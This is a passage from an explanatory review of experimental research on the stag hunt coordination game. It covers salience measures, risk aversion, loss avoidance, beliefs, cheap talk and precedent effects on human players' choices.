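| Game 1 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Game 2 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.38 |

The exponentials make the measure look more exotic than it is. Relative salience is above 1 exactly when

2R + S > 2P + T,

whereas stag is risk-dominant when R + S > P + T. The only change is that the payoffs from matching the partner count twice. That is how a player would choose who thought, about either action, that the partner had a two-thirds chance of doing the same. In Game 1, the comparison is 28 against 29, so hare wins by a hair. In Game 2, it is 168 against 99.

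Relative salience also puts Battalio and colleagues' three games in the right order, with values of 0.80, 1.09 and 1.23 from top to bottom. But people mostly gave up on stag even in the two games with values above 1. Stag averaged only 24% across the three games in the last round, so it can't have averaged more than 37% in those two. Silva accepts that a value just above 1 isn't enough, and finds that relative salience must on average exceed about 1.15 for most people to keep hunting stag.

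### Fitting old games and predicting new ones

Silva tested relative salience on the ten collected experiments, which cover 33 payoff structures and about 2,530 people. An increase of 0.1 in relative salience went with about 4.5 percentage points more stag choices in the first round and 8 more in the last. Relative salience still significantly predicted last-round choices even when the statistical model also included the basin, the premium, relative riskiness and Kendall's components. In that full model, it did not significantly predict first-round choices. Relative riskiness predicted first-round choices in a model that included only it and relative salience.

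The comparison pools experiments in which a point was worth different amounts. This puts the optimisation premium and the behavioural value at a disadvantage, because both are measured in points. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten makes both measures ten times larger but leaves the basin, relative riskiness and relative salience unchanged.

Silva's results do not show whether relative salience would predict the choices in a new experiment. The model was fitted to the same choices it classified, and it included a separate adjustment for each experiment, which a forecaster would not have for a new one. It did best in games where one action was far more salient than the other, which supplied only 568 of the 2,528 choices. In the last round of those games, it correctly classified 84% of hare choices and 72% of stag choices, a gain of 24 percentage points over guessing hare for everyone.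 In games where the two saliences were within 5% of each other, about 42% of the data, relative salience did not reliably predict choices.

Silva's sample excluded the eight of Dal Bó and colleagues' 16 simultaneous games in which stag is risk-dominant, so those eight allow a small independent check. Relative salience predicts the order of their last-round stag rates slightly better than the basin does. It misorders one of the 28 possible pairs of games, and the basin misorders two.

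Relative salience is worse at predicting the majority choice. It is above 1, predicting stag, in 14 of the full set of 16 games, but a majority hunted stag in only seven of those 14 in the last round. Raising the cutoff to 1.15 gives 13 correct predictions, two misses and a tie, which is one fewer correct than risk dominance. Relative salience also puts two games in the wrong order, as the basin does. It is 1.26 in the game with T = 45 and S = 20 but only 1.12 in the game with T = 85 and S = 40, where more people hunted stag.

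These 16 games are an imperfect test because they never vary the advantage of joint stag over joint hare, which is what relative salience adds to the older measures. A formula could also fit 33 stag hunts by luck, so a proper test would fix the formula and the cutoff in advance and apply them to many new games. Such a test could be large. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, analysed more than 90,000 first-time choices in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on those choices predicted people better than the leading theories did, so the theories had missed some regularity in the data.

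Some features of a game affect none of these measures but may still affect what people choose. In the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, subtracting 500 from every payoff leaves the basin, the premium, relative riskiness, b and relative salience unchanged. But a shared stag now pays 500, a hare pays 300 and a lone stag hunter loses 500, so people who hate losing money may be more drawn to hare. Rydval and Ortmann, in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, ran an experiment on whether this motive settles the conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance. A better way of combining the two criteria wouldn't help predict choices in every game either. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a two-by-two coordination game in which one equilibrium met both criteria, but only half of the players chose the action that leads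 to it.

### Why a bigger prize matters

Jagau comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward. People made one-shot choices from lists of games and got no feedback between games, so they could not learn from earlier partners or build up a history with them. Jagau measured risk dominance by players' incentives to choose one action over the other, and payoff dominance by the effect of a player's choice on the partner's payoff. Either measure can change while the other stays fixed, whereas the losses and the reward changed together in Battalio and colleagues' games.

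Risk dominance and payoff dominance both affected people's choices. Jagau also asked people what they expected others to do, and differences in these beliefs could account for their response to risk dominance and most of their response to payoff dominance. Beliefs therefore largely explain why choices depend on payoffs that shouldn't matter.

For example, suppose a player in Kendall's two games expects 50% of the others to hunt stag in Game 1 and 65% in Game 2, because a prize of 71 points seems more likely to tempt them than a prize of one point. The threshold is 54% in both games, so the player's best reply is hare in Game 1 and stag in Game 2. These choices maximise the player's own average payoff, so they require no generosity or team spirit. Best-reply invariance still holds, since the best reply to any given belief is the same in both games, but the player's belief changes with the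 prize.

In some games, people's choices departed from what would have earned them the most on average given their stated beliefs. Jagau sees signs that concern for others, or social projection (the tendency to assume that other people will do as one does oneself), played a minor role. Projection also makes stated beliefs harder to interpret, since someone who has already decided on stag may report optimism about the others as a result. Jagau's design deliberately removes learning, so its results are relevant to the 17-point gap that Kendall's groups started with, but much less so to the 38-point gap they ended with.

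## Whether choosing hare reflects risk aversion or beliefs

A person who hunts hare may dislike gambles or may doubt that the partner will hunt stag, and the choice looks the same either way. Two results point towards doubt about the partner. When Dal Bó and colleagues paid players in chances of a prize, which should make a dislike of gambles irrelevant, the players chose much as before. Jagau found that people's choices mostly followed what they expected of others. But both experiments compared groups or games, so they don't explain why one person hunts hare while another hunts stag in the same game. To learn that, researchers have to measure each person's risk attitude and beliefs separately.

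### How much a dislike of gambles can change

Economists represent a dislike of gambles with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of money adds less value than the one before. A common form is u(x) = xᵃ. A player with a = 1 cares only about the average payoff. Players dislike gambles if a is below 1 and like them if a is above 1. In the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, stag is worth playing when p × 1000ᵃ is at least 800ᵃ, so the belief threshold is 0.8ᵃ.

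| a | Belief threshold | Basin of stag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

In *Patience and coordination in the repeated stag hunt*, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2011) estimated the average value of 0.63 from the lottery choices of 167 students.

The basin shrinks because a risk-averse player values the first 800 points more, per point, than the last 200. At a = 0.5, a payoff of 800 is worth 28.3 units of utility and a payoff of 1000 is worth 31.6. Hunting stag alone loses 28.3 units compared with hunting hare, and hunting hare against a stag hunter loses 3.3 compared with hunting stag. The first loss is more than eight times the second, although in points it is only four times as large. Risk aversion can also change which action is risk-dominant. If a hare is worth 400, the threshold is 0.4 for a risk-neutral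 player and 0.63 for a player with a = 0.5, so the second player would hunt hare against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either.

However, the two players choose differently only if their beliefs fall between their thresholds. In the original hunt, both hunt stag if they are 95% sure that their partner will, and both hunt hare if they are only 60% sure. If people's beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only about 9% would fall between the thresholds of 80% and 89%. So risk aversion could be common and still affect few choices.

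### Comparing a hunt with a lottery

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, compared the risk of a die throw with the risk of relying on other people's choices. Their 174 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona each made 40 choices between a safe amount and an option that paid €15 or nothing. In ten choices, a die throw gave them a two-thirds chance of the €15. In the other 30, they got the €15 only if enough other members of their group also turned down the safe amount. The groups had four, seven or ten members, and success required a third, two thirds or all of the others. The safe amount rose from €1.50 to €15 in steps of €1.50. The students learned nothing about each other's choices until the end, when the experimenters paid each of them for one of the 40.

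Most people took the risk when the safe amount was low and chose the safe amount when it was above some cutoff. The averages below are for the 124 people in Frankfurt who did this consistently and did not prefer the lottery to a certain €15.

| What the €15 depended on | Highest safe amount turned down, on average |
|---|---|
| A die, with two chances in three | €7.50 |
| A third of the others joining | €9.10 |
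| Two thirds of the others joining | €6.50 |
| All of the others joining | €4.50 |

The lottery paid €10 on average, so these people were somewhat risk-averse as a group. But risk aversion can't explain why the same people turned down €9.10 in one group task and only €4.50 in another, because the prizes were identical. The difference has to come from what they thought the others would do.

The design also lets us infer beliefs without knowing anyone's utility function. The lottery and the group tasks all pay €15 or nothing, so a player with the same cutoff in both must think the group task has about a two-thirds chance of success, however much they dislike gambles. A higher cutoff in the group task means the player thinks success is more likely than that. By this test, 72 of 131 people in Frankfurt thought a task needing a third of the others was more likely to pay out than the lottery, and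 20 thought it was less likely. When the task needed everyone, 15 thought it was more likely to pay out and 100 thought it was less likely.

Heinemann and colleagues used the same comparison to estimate people's beliefs more precisely. Most people were too pessimistic about tasks that needed only a third of the other players to join, and too optimistic about the rest, sometimes by a lot. For example, if seven people drawn at random from the Frankfurt sample had to join, all seven would do so only 9% of the time, even when the safe amount was €1.50.

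Risk attitude nevertheless helped to explain differences between people. In Frankfurt, people who chose the lottery one more time out of ten took the risk in a group task about 0.55 more times out of ten, on average. In a follow-up with 84 people at a meeting of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, the figure was 0.38. Both results are statistically strong. Part of the link could come from the format, because the lottery and the group tasks used nearly identical lists. Someone who tends to switch near the middle of any list would appear to treat both kinds of risk alike.

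### A repeated hunt in which risk attitude made no difference

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found no such link. They put students at George Mason University into fixed pairs for ten rounds. A shared stag paid each player 75 cents, a hare paid 50 cents and hunting stag alone paid nothing. Afterwards, the students made 20 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, to measure their risk attitude. They also made 20 choices between $10 the next day and a larger sum a week later, to measure patience, and solved 60 visual puzzles, to measure cognitive skill.

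The students hunted stag 64% of the time. After allowing for the other traits, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues estimated that a student who was one standard deviation more tolerant of risk hunted stag 0.3 percentage points more often. The standard error was 3.4 points, so the data rule out a large effect but not one of five points. The corresponding estimate for cognitive skill was −0.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1.

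Patience did matter, but it affected pairs' results more than individuals' choices. When both players were one standard deviation more patient, the pair coordinated on stag about 15 percentage points more often and earned $1.20 more over the ten rounds. Patient individuals hunted stag only slightly more often than others, but they were more likely to repeat their last choice, which made it easier for a partner to coordinate with them. This matters because only 51% of players who hunted stag alone tried it again in the next round.

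Risk attitude may have made so little difference because players spent ten rounds with the same partner. Suppose a player tries stag in the first round. If the partner joins in, both hunt stag to the end, and if not, the player hunts hare from then on. The player earns $7.50 if the partner joins in and $4.50 otherwise, compared with $5 from always hunting hare. Trying stag is therefore worthwhile for a risk-neutral player if the chance that the partner joins in is at least 17%, and for a risk-averse player with a = 0.5 if it is at least 19%. In a single hunt with the same payoffs, the thresholds would be 67% and 82%. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest another reason. Players saw only their own earnings after each round, so they could learn about the partner only by hunting stag.

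*Which Expectations to Follow* (Neumann, Bengart and Vogt, 2023) reviews other experiments, whose results are also mixed. Some found a clear effect of risk attitude, some a small one and some none. In one, by Büyükboyacı, people's choices depended on the other players' risk attitudes and not on their own. That makes sense if people choose by what they expect their partner to do, since a partner who likes gambles is more likely to hunt stag.

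People's choices between lotteries may also be a poor guide to how they act when the risk comes from a partner. *Social Context and Behavior under Uncertainty* (Feldhaus, 2016) describes an experiment by Feldhaus, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels that compared a stag hunt with an otherwise identical choice in which chance created the risk. People took the risk more often when it came from another player. Earlier research on trust games, where the partner can gain by letting the player down, had found the opposite. The researchers' explanation is that people are more optimistic when everyone's interests are aligned. If so, someone who turns down lotteries may still choose stag.

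### When a choice can lose money

If people care only about their final wealth, subtracting the same small amount from every payoff should make little difference to their choices. But people may treat losses differently from gains, and Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025), in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, distinguish two ways they might do this. Loss aversion means that each unit lost counts for more than a unit gained, so a loss of 20 feels twice as bad as a loss of 10 and perhaps as bad as missing a gain of 40. Loss avoidance means that any loss carries a fixed penalty, whatever its size. A gain of x is worth x, and a negative payoff x is worth λx − b, where loss aversion makes λ larger than 1 and loss avoidance makes b larger than 0.

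The two motives can lead a hunter toward opposite choices. Rydval and Ortmann gave 177 students in Prague the five games below, with payoffs in Czech koruna (about 30 to the dollar at the time). The students chose once in each game without feedback, and the experimenters paid about 15% of the pairs for one game, in addition to an initial sum.

| Game | Shared stag | Stag alone | Hare | Belief threshold | Chose stag |
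|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 30 | 0.29 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 50 | 0.57 | 48.0% |
| 3 | 20 | −50 | −10 | 0.57 | 58.2% |
| 4 | 240 | 30 | 150 | 0.57 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 60 | −150 | −30 | 0.57 | 47.5% |

Game 3 is Game 2 with 60 subtracted from every payoff. Game 4 is Game 2 with every payoff tripled, and Game 5 is Game 4 with 180 subtracted from every payoff. Tripling the gains made no difference to people's choices, so there was no sign that larger stakes made them more cautious.

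Stag was about ten percentage points more common in Game 3, where hunting hare guarantees a loss of 10, than in Game 2. Loss aversion predicts that stag would be less common. If losses count double, the threshold in Game 3 rises from 0.57 to 0.67, because the loss from hunting stag alone is much larger than the loss from hunting hare. The result fits loss avoidance better, since a fixed penalty of 30 for any loss lowers the threshold from 0.57 to 0.40, because only a shared stag avoids the penalty. However, 72% of people made the same choice in both games, while 19% moved from hare to stag and 9% moved from stag to hare.

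The effect disappeared in Game 5, where hunting stag alone loses 150. Rydval and Ortmann think this large possible loss triggered loss aversion. But the same penalty of 30 also has less effect when the other payoffs are three times as large. It lowers the threshold in Game 5 only to 0.50, so some of the weakening would happen without loss aversion.

Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2012), in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, also studied how payoff levels affect choices. They used games with no losses, games in which only a lone stag hunter takes a loss, and games in which everyone takes a loss except hunters who share a stag. According to Kuper-Smith and Korn, the results support loss avoidance, but differences in average payoffs or in loss aversion could also explain them.

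To separate these explanations, Kuper-Smith and Korn subtracted larger and larger constants from one set of payoffs, which gave five categories of game. In their Stag Hunt, hare paid more against a stag hunter than against a hare hunter. They ran two online experiments with 603 participants each. They randomly assigned each participant to one category, and each made one choice in the Stag Hunt.

| Category | Which payoffs are losses | Effect of loss avoidance on stag | Stag, first experiment | Stag, second experiment |
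|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 82% (with category 5) | 78% (with category 5) |
| 2 | Stag alone | Lowers it | 77% | 74% |
| 3 | Stag alone and joint hare | None | 92% | 90% |
| 4 | All except a shared stag | Raises it | 99% | 87% |
| 5 | All | None | 82% (with category 1) | 78% (with category 1) |

In category 2, hare guarantees a gain, while in category 4 it guarantees a loss that players can avoid only if both hunt stag. As loss avoidance predicts, players chose stag more often in category 4 than in category 2, 99% against 77% in the first experiment and 87% against 74% in the second. Generosity alone doesn't explain the higher rate in category 4. In the first experiment, only 25% of the people in that category cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma of the same category, where the only way to gain was to defect on a cooperator.

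Category 3 is harder to explain. A player there loses if the partner hunts hare and gains if the partner hunts stag, whatever the player does, so loss avoidance gives no reason to prefer either action. Loss aversion favours hare, because it magnifies the difference between the two possible losses. Yet stag was about ten percentage points more common than in categories 1 and 5 in both experiments, so something else must have influenced the choices. The second experiment also gave weaker support for loss avoidance overall, since the rate in category 4 was not reliably higher than in categories 1, 3 and 5 combined. The choices were hypothetical, so the very high rates are a poor guide to what people would do with their own money.

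Even the clearest of these effects may work partly through beliefs. Rydval and Ortmann note that Camerer treats loss avoidance as a rule for predicting other people. Under this rule, a player expects the partner to reject an action that is sure to lose money, and therefore to choose stag. Even a player who didn't mind losses would then have a reason to hunt stag in category 4.

### What players expect of each other

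Neumann and colleagues measured risk attitude and beliefs in the same people. They ran a single hunt at the University of Magdeburg and analysed the choices of 142 participants. A shared stag paid 200 points and hunting stag alone paid nothing. Hare paid 120 points against a stag hunter and 150 against another hare hunter, which gives a threshold of 0.65. Each player also chose between 13 pairs of lotteries with the same payoffs but known odds.

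The researchers also asked players for two kinds of belief and paid them for accuracy. A first-order belief is what a player thinks the partner will do. A second-order belief is what the player thinks the partner expects the player to do.

Most players (83%) chose stag. The median estimate of the chance that the partner would choose stag was 90% among stag hunters and 40% among hare hunters. The two groups made very similar choices between lotteries. In a statistical model that included first-order beliefs and risk attitude, beliefs accounted for about 94% of the explanatory power. Risk attitude had no reliable direct effect, but it was weakly linked to beliefs, so it might have affected choices indirectly.

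With beliefs this extreme, risk attitude is unlikely to change a player's choice. For a player with a = 0.5, the threshold in this game rises from 0.65 to 0.79. The typical stag hunter, who saw a 90% chance that the other player would hunt stag, would still hunt stag, and the typical hare hunter, who saw a 40% chance, would hunt hare at either threshold. The null result is also less informative than the sample size suggests, because only 24 people hunted hare.

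Second-order beliefs predicted choices somewhat better than first-order beliefs did. The reason is unclear because the two were closely correlated (0.81). A partner who expects the player to hunt stag has a reason to hunt it too, so the partner's expectations are useful evidence of what the partner will do. A player might also hunt stag to avoid letting down a partner who is counting on it.

People might also choose first and then state beliefs that fit their choice. Someone who has picked stag, for example, may overstate the chance of success. Neumann and colleagues asked some players for their beliefs before the hunt and others afterwards, and the order made little difference. This is some evidence against that explanation, but a better test is to change people's beliefs and see whether their choices change too.

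### Changing beliefs with a label

In *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, Jansson and Eriksson (2015) had students in Stockholm play a stag hunt. A shared stag paid each player 150 kronor, a hare paid 100 and hunting stag alone paid nothing, so stag paid more on average only if the partner's chance of choosing it was above two thirds. In the first experiment, 234 people answered questions about how far they trust others, and the researchers labelled each of them a "high truster" or a "low truster". The participants then played with a series of anonymous partners, with different information about the labels each time.

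Players hunted stag 58% of the time when they knew their partner was a high truster and 31% of the time when they knew their partner was a low truster. When the partner knew whether the player was a high or low truster, high trusters hunted stag 52% of the time and low trusters 31%. When the partner didn't know, or the player couldn't tell whether the partner knew, the rates were 49% and 43%. How much players generally trusted others therefore had little effect on its own.

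The second experiment is more convincing. Jansson and Eriksson gave 104 people labels at random, told them the labels were random, and had each person play under both labels.

| What the players knew | Label "high truster" | Label "low truster" |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's label, which the partner also knew | 67% hunted stag | 27% hunted stag |
| Their own label, which the partner also knew | 59% hunted stag | 25% hunted stag |

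Without labels, 56% hunted stag. A random label carries no information about a player's character and can't change their taste for gambles, but it can still affect choices if each player expects the other to act on it. A player labelled a low truster may hunt hare because they expect the partner to see the label and do the same. People who played under both labels may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for, but the gaps between labels were similar in the first round, before anyone had switched.

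The players still weren't calculating very exactly. Partners publicly labelled as high trusters hunted stag 59% of the time, so hunting stag with one of them earned about 88 kronor on average, less than the 100 from hunting hare. Yet 67% of players hunted stag with these partners. Either they overestimated how likely the partner was to hunt stag, or they had some other reason to hunt it themselves.

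### Ten seconds to decide

In *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019) found that people chose hare less often when they had to decide quickly. If hare came from an instinctive fear of being let down, they should have chosen it more often. In the study, 185 students in Rome played four one-shot games with different partners and no feedback. The basin of stag was one quarter in two of the games, three eighths in another and one eighth in the last, so hare was risk-dominant in all four. The researchers gave 88 of the students ten seconds for each choice and set no limit for the other 97.

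Students with a time limit chose stag 62.85% of the time, compared with 52.32% for students without one. They took 8.6 seconds on average, while the students without a limit took 16.7. The analysis left out 29 choices that came too late. If all of them had been hare, the stag rate under time pressure would fall to about 58%, which would cut the gap by about half.

Belloc and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry fall back on habits from daily life, where joining in with others often benefits them. They did not measure beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether hurried players were more confident that their partners would hunt stag or just didn't think about what their partners would do. The experiment also gives weak evidence that risk attitude affects the choice. People who described themselves as more willing to take risks hunted stag more often, but the result was borderline significant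 once the analysis accounted for each person making four choices.

### Reading other people

If beliefs matter so much, people who are better at working out what others think might coordinate better. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger tested this with 606 students at Purdue University in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2025, revised July 2026). They measured the students' theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's mental states, by asking them to look at photographs of eyes and pick the emotion each pair expressed.

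The students first played seven stag hunts without feedback. A shared stag paid 70 points, hunting stag alone paid 10, and a hare paid between 20 and 60. From these choices, Gill and colleagues calculated a Coordination Attraction Score between 0 and 1, in which each stag choice counts in proportion to the basin of stag in that game. A student who chose stag in only four games would score 0.74 if those games had the largest basins and 0.40 if they had the smallest. Students therefore score higher if they choose stag more often or in games where its basin is larger.

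The main task was a longer game in which pairs stayed together for three rounds. Before the stag hunt in each round, each player could invest 15 points to raise the value of a shared stag for both players for the rest of the game. A shared stag was worth 87 points at the start, a hare 73 and hunting stag alone 17, so the belief threshold began at 0.8. In the games where each investment added 20 points, the threshold fell to about 0.51 if both players invested in the first round. But the investment was wasted if they then failed to hunt stag together.

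Students who scored higher on theory of mind or on the Coordination Attraction Score were more likely to invest and to hunt stag. Pairs reached their best possible outcome in 43% of games. They were about five percentage points more likely to reach it if their average theory of mind score was one standard deviation higher, and about seven points more likely if their average Coordination Attraction Score was one standard deviation higher. Cognitive ability had only weak effects, as in the experiment by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues.

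These effects are modest and concern investment as well as the choice of stag. The theory-of-mind result fits an account based on beliefs, although the players never saw each other and so couldn't read each other's eyes. The Coordination Attraction Score can't separate beliefs from preferences. A student may choose stag across seven games because they are optimistic about other people, like gambles or want to help their partner, and any of these could carry over to the next task.

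### What "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" can mean

Hunting hare is not enough on its own to show that a person is risk-averse. In the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, what a choice reveals depends on what the player believes:

| Believed chance that the partner hunts stag | Stag implies | Hare implies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | a above 3.1 | a below 3.1 |
| 85% | a above 0.73 | a below 0.73 |
| 95% | a above 0.23 | a below 0.23 |

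If a player believes there is a 50% chance that the other player will hunt stag, hunting hare is almost no evidence about their attitude to risk. A risk-neutral player would hunt hare, and so would many people who enjoy gambling. At 85%, hunting hare is evidence of risk aversion, because a risk-neutral player would hunt stag. The average student in the study by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, whose a is 0.63, would hunt hare at 85%. At 95%, even a fairly risk-averse player would hunt stag.

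A hare choice can fairly be called risk-averse if the player's estimate of the chance that the partner will hunt stag is above the threshold at which a risk-neutral player would switch to stag. A stag choice can be called risk-seeking if the estimate is below that threshold and nothing else explains the choice, but other explanations are hard to rule out. A player who is only 50% sure of the partner would need an extreme liking for gambles to hunt stag for that reason alone, so concern for the partner or error is a likelier explanation. In a repeated game, the player may also be trying to find out what the partner will do.

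In the experiment by Neumann and colleagues, 77% of players chose the option with the highest expected payoff, given their stated beliefs about their partner. Risk neutrality is enough to explain all of those choices, whether hare or stag. Only the choices of the remaining 23% could suggest risk aversion or risk seeking.

The terms "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" are most misleading when used to explain differences between groups or conditions. In the second experiment by Jansson and Eriksson, the same people hunted stag 59% of the time when the partner saw them labelled as high trusters and 25% of the time when the partner saw the other label. It would be a mistake to call them risk-seeking under one label and risk-averse under the other, because the label changed how they expected the partner to respond.

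## How talk, precedent and group size change the outcome

If a label assigned at random can change what people expect of a partner, a direct message should be able to do more. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Cooper and colleagues tested its effect in the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0. In one treatment, one player in each pair told the other which action they intended to choose, and in another, both did so at the same time. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that in the last 11 of the 22 rounds, both players hunted stag in 0% of the hunts without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages.

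A one-way message reassures the receiver but not the sender, who still needs to be 80% sure that the receiver will hunt stag. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, connect this to how many steps ahead people think. Suppose a player assumes that the partner picks an action at random, announces it honestly and ignores messages. This player hunts stag after receiving the message "stag". But when only this player can send a message, the partner seems equally likely to hunt stag or hare, so the player announces hare and hunts it. Two-way messages solve the problem because the player hears from the partner before choosing. A player who thinks one step further expects the partner to respond to messages, and so announces stag and hunts it whether messages go one way or both ways.

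### Aumann's objection

Aumann's argument, which persuaded Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance, uses a slightly different game:

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **Player plays hare** | 8 | 7 |

In Aumann's game, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 7/8. A player who has decided on hare still wants the partner to hunt stag, because they then get 8 instead of 7. A player who has decided on stag wants this too, so both have a reason to say "I will play stag". Aumann concludes that the message conveys nothing about what the sender will do. This objection doesn't apply to Cooper and colleagues' game, where a hare hunter gets 800 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing by misleading them.

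The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought this argument was strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. A sender who is sure of being believed gets 9 by keeping their word and 8 by breaking it. If the chance of being believed is q, stag gives the sender 9q on average and hare gives 7 + q, so keeping their word is better when q is above 7/8. Trust and distrust in the message would therefore both be self-fulfilling. Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling if the sender chooses an action before sending the message, but was less sure if the message comes first.

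Charness tested both ideas with students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing partners in groups of six, and one player in each pair wrote down an intended action for the other to read. In one game, which used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, both players hunted stag 86% of the time with a message and 17% of the time without one.

Charness varied whether the sender wrote the message before or after choosing an action, using a second game that was the same except that a lone stag hunter got 10 instead of 0. Both players hunted stag in 88% of hunts when the message came first, 38% when the action came first, and 13% without messages. The receiver can't see the sender's choice in either case, so there is no obvious theoretical reason for the order to matter. The 38% is an average over six groups, of which two hunted stag almost all the time, two soon settled on hare, and two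 were still mixed after ten rounds.

Charness used a Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether people hunted stag only because they had promised to in writing. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept the promise only about one time in ten, so a written promise evidently doesn't hold people to an action when breaking it always earns them more.

### Why the tests of Aumann's argument disagree

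Clark and colleagues got a very different result in Manchester, where both players announced their intentions by computer. The researchers compared Cooper and colleagues' game with one to which Aumann's objection applies.

| | Hare pays 800 either way | Hare pays 900 against stag and 700 against hare |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunted stag, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunted stag, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
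| One hunted stag alone, without messages | 30% | 27% |
| One hunted stag alone, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Both kept an agreement to hunt stag | 93% | 25% |

Players announced stag more than 80% of the time in both games, but the announcements were much less reliable in the second, where each player hunted stag only about half the time even after both had announced it. Against such a partner, stag averaged 496 points and hare 799, so players had good reason to doubt the announcements. The rates in the table imply that messages raised average earnings from 684 points to 886 in the first game but lowered them slightly in the second, from 649 to 638, because so many more people hunted stag alone.

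Players still settled on hare in a third game that removed the incentive to mislead. Hare paid 900 against another hare hunter and 700 against a stag hunter, so a hare hunter wanted the partner to hunt hare too. Players kept most of their agreements, but only about half of their announcements were for stag. Clark and colleagues suspect that 900 was close enough to the 1000 for hunting stag together that few players wanted to try for more.

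The payoffs don't explain why the results from Barcelona and Manchester differ, because Charness ran Clark and colleagues' second game with one-way messages, and both players hunted stag 84% of the time. Two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one. Ellingsen and Östling report that Burton, Loomes and Sefton found both players hunting stag in 52% of hunts with one-way messages and only 34% with two-way messages, whereas in Cooper and colleagues' experiment two-way messages led to more joint stag hunting. Handwritten messages may also be more convincing than messages on a screen, and students in the two cities may have had different expectations of their fellow players.

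Charness's data support part of Aumann's argument. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, senders hunted hare 23 times and admitted it 20 of those times. With the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' second game, they hunted hare 13 times and never admitted it. So people hide a plan to hunt hare when they gain by hiding it. But with the second set of payoffs, senders still kept their word 89% of the time, just above the 87.5% at which stag becomes the better reply. Receivers could trust the message because so few senders planned to hunt hare, and having to send a message may itself have led senders to plan on stag.

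Talk may help less when a player is unsure which game they are in. McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, paired a player who knew whether the game was a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma with one who knew only the odds. Sending messages benefited the informed player when the Stag Hunt's belief threshold was 0.4, but not when it was two thirds. In the riskier Stag Hunt, a hare hunter also gains by misleading the partner, so either the higher risk or the messages' lower credibility could explain the difference.

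### Seeing what a partner did before

A player can also judge a partner by past behaviour. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared the effect of this information with that of talk. Players earned 70 points for hunting stag together, 55 for hunting hare and 10 for hunting stag alone. Partners changed every round. From the second round on, one player in each pair received either a message from the partner or a report of what the partner had just done with someone else.

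| What one player in each pair learned | Players who chose stag | Pairs who chose the same action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% |
| The partner's message | 84% | 84% |
| The partner's last action | 76% | 67% |

Messages reliably made partners more likely to choose the same action. Stag choices also rose, but with only three sessions per treatment, the increase was not statistically reliable. Aumann's objection doesn't apply to this game, and 98% of receivers chose stag after a stag message.

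Messages correctly predicted the partner's choice 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the partner's last action. People were also surprisingly forgiving, as 56% still hunted stag after seeing that their partner had just hunted hare. Only 41% of such partners switched to stag, well below the 75% threshold at which hunting stag becomes the better choice. In a follow-up, *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich let players see both the partner's message and the partner's last action. Outcomes were better when the two matched and worse when they conflicted.

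### How much a precedent matters

A group that keeps playing together can treat its earlier results as a precedent for what to expect next. In a 1991 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Richard Beil, people chose numbers from 1 to 7 and their payoffs depended on the group's median. In every group, the median from the first round persisted to the end. Precedent could explain this kind of persistence, but so could caution, since a group of cautious people might choose the safe option in the first round and keep choosing it whatever happened before.

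Al-Ubaydli separated these explanations in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?* by assigning precedents at random. Seven players chose between stag and hare, and their payoffs depended on the median choice. In some groups, four of the seven were computers that all made the same randomly selected choice in the first two rounds, which determined the median. The computers then dropped out, and the three people played a third round among themselves. For comparison, groups of seven people played two rounds and then split into groups of three.

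| Source of the precedent | Groups that stayed with stag | Groups that stayed with hare |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Computers | 9 of 9 | 3 of 10 |

A stag precedent raised the chance of stag in the third round by 100 percentage points when people created the precedent themselves, and by 30 points when computers created it. The 30-point increase was borderline significant, with 19 groups.

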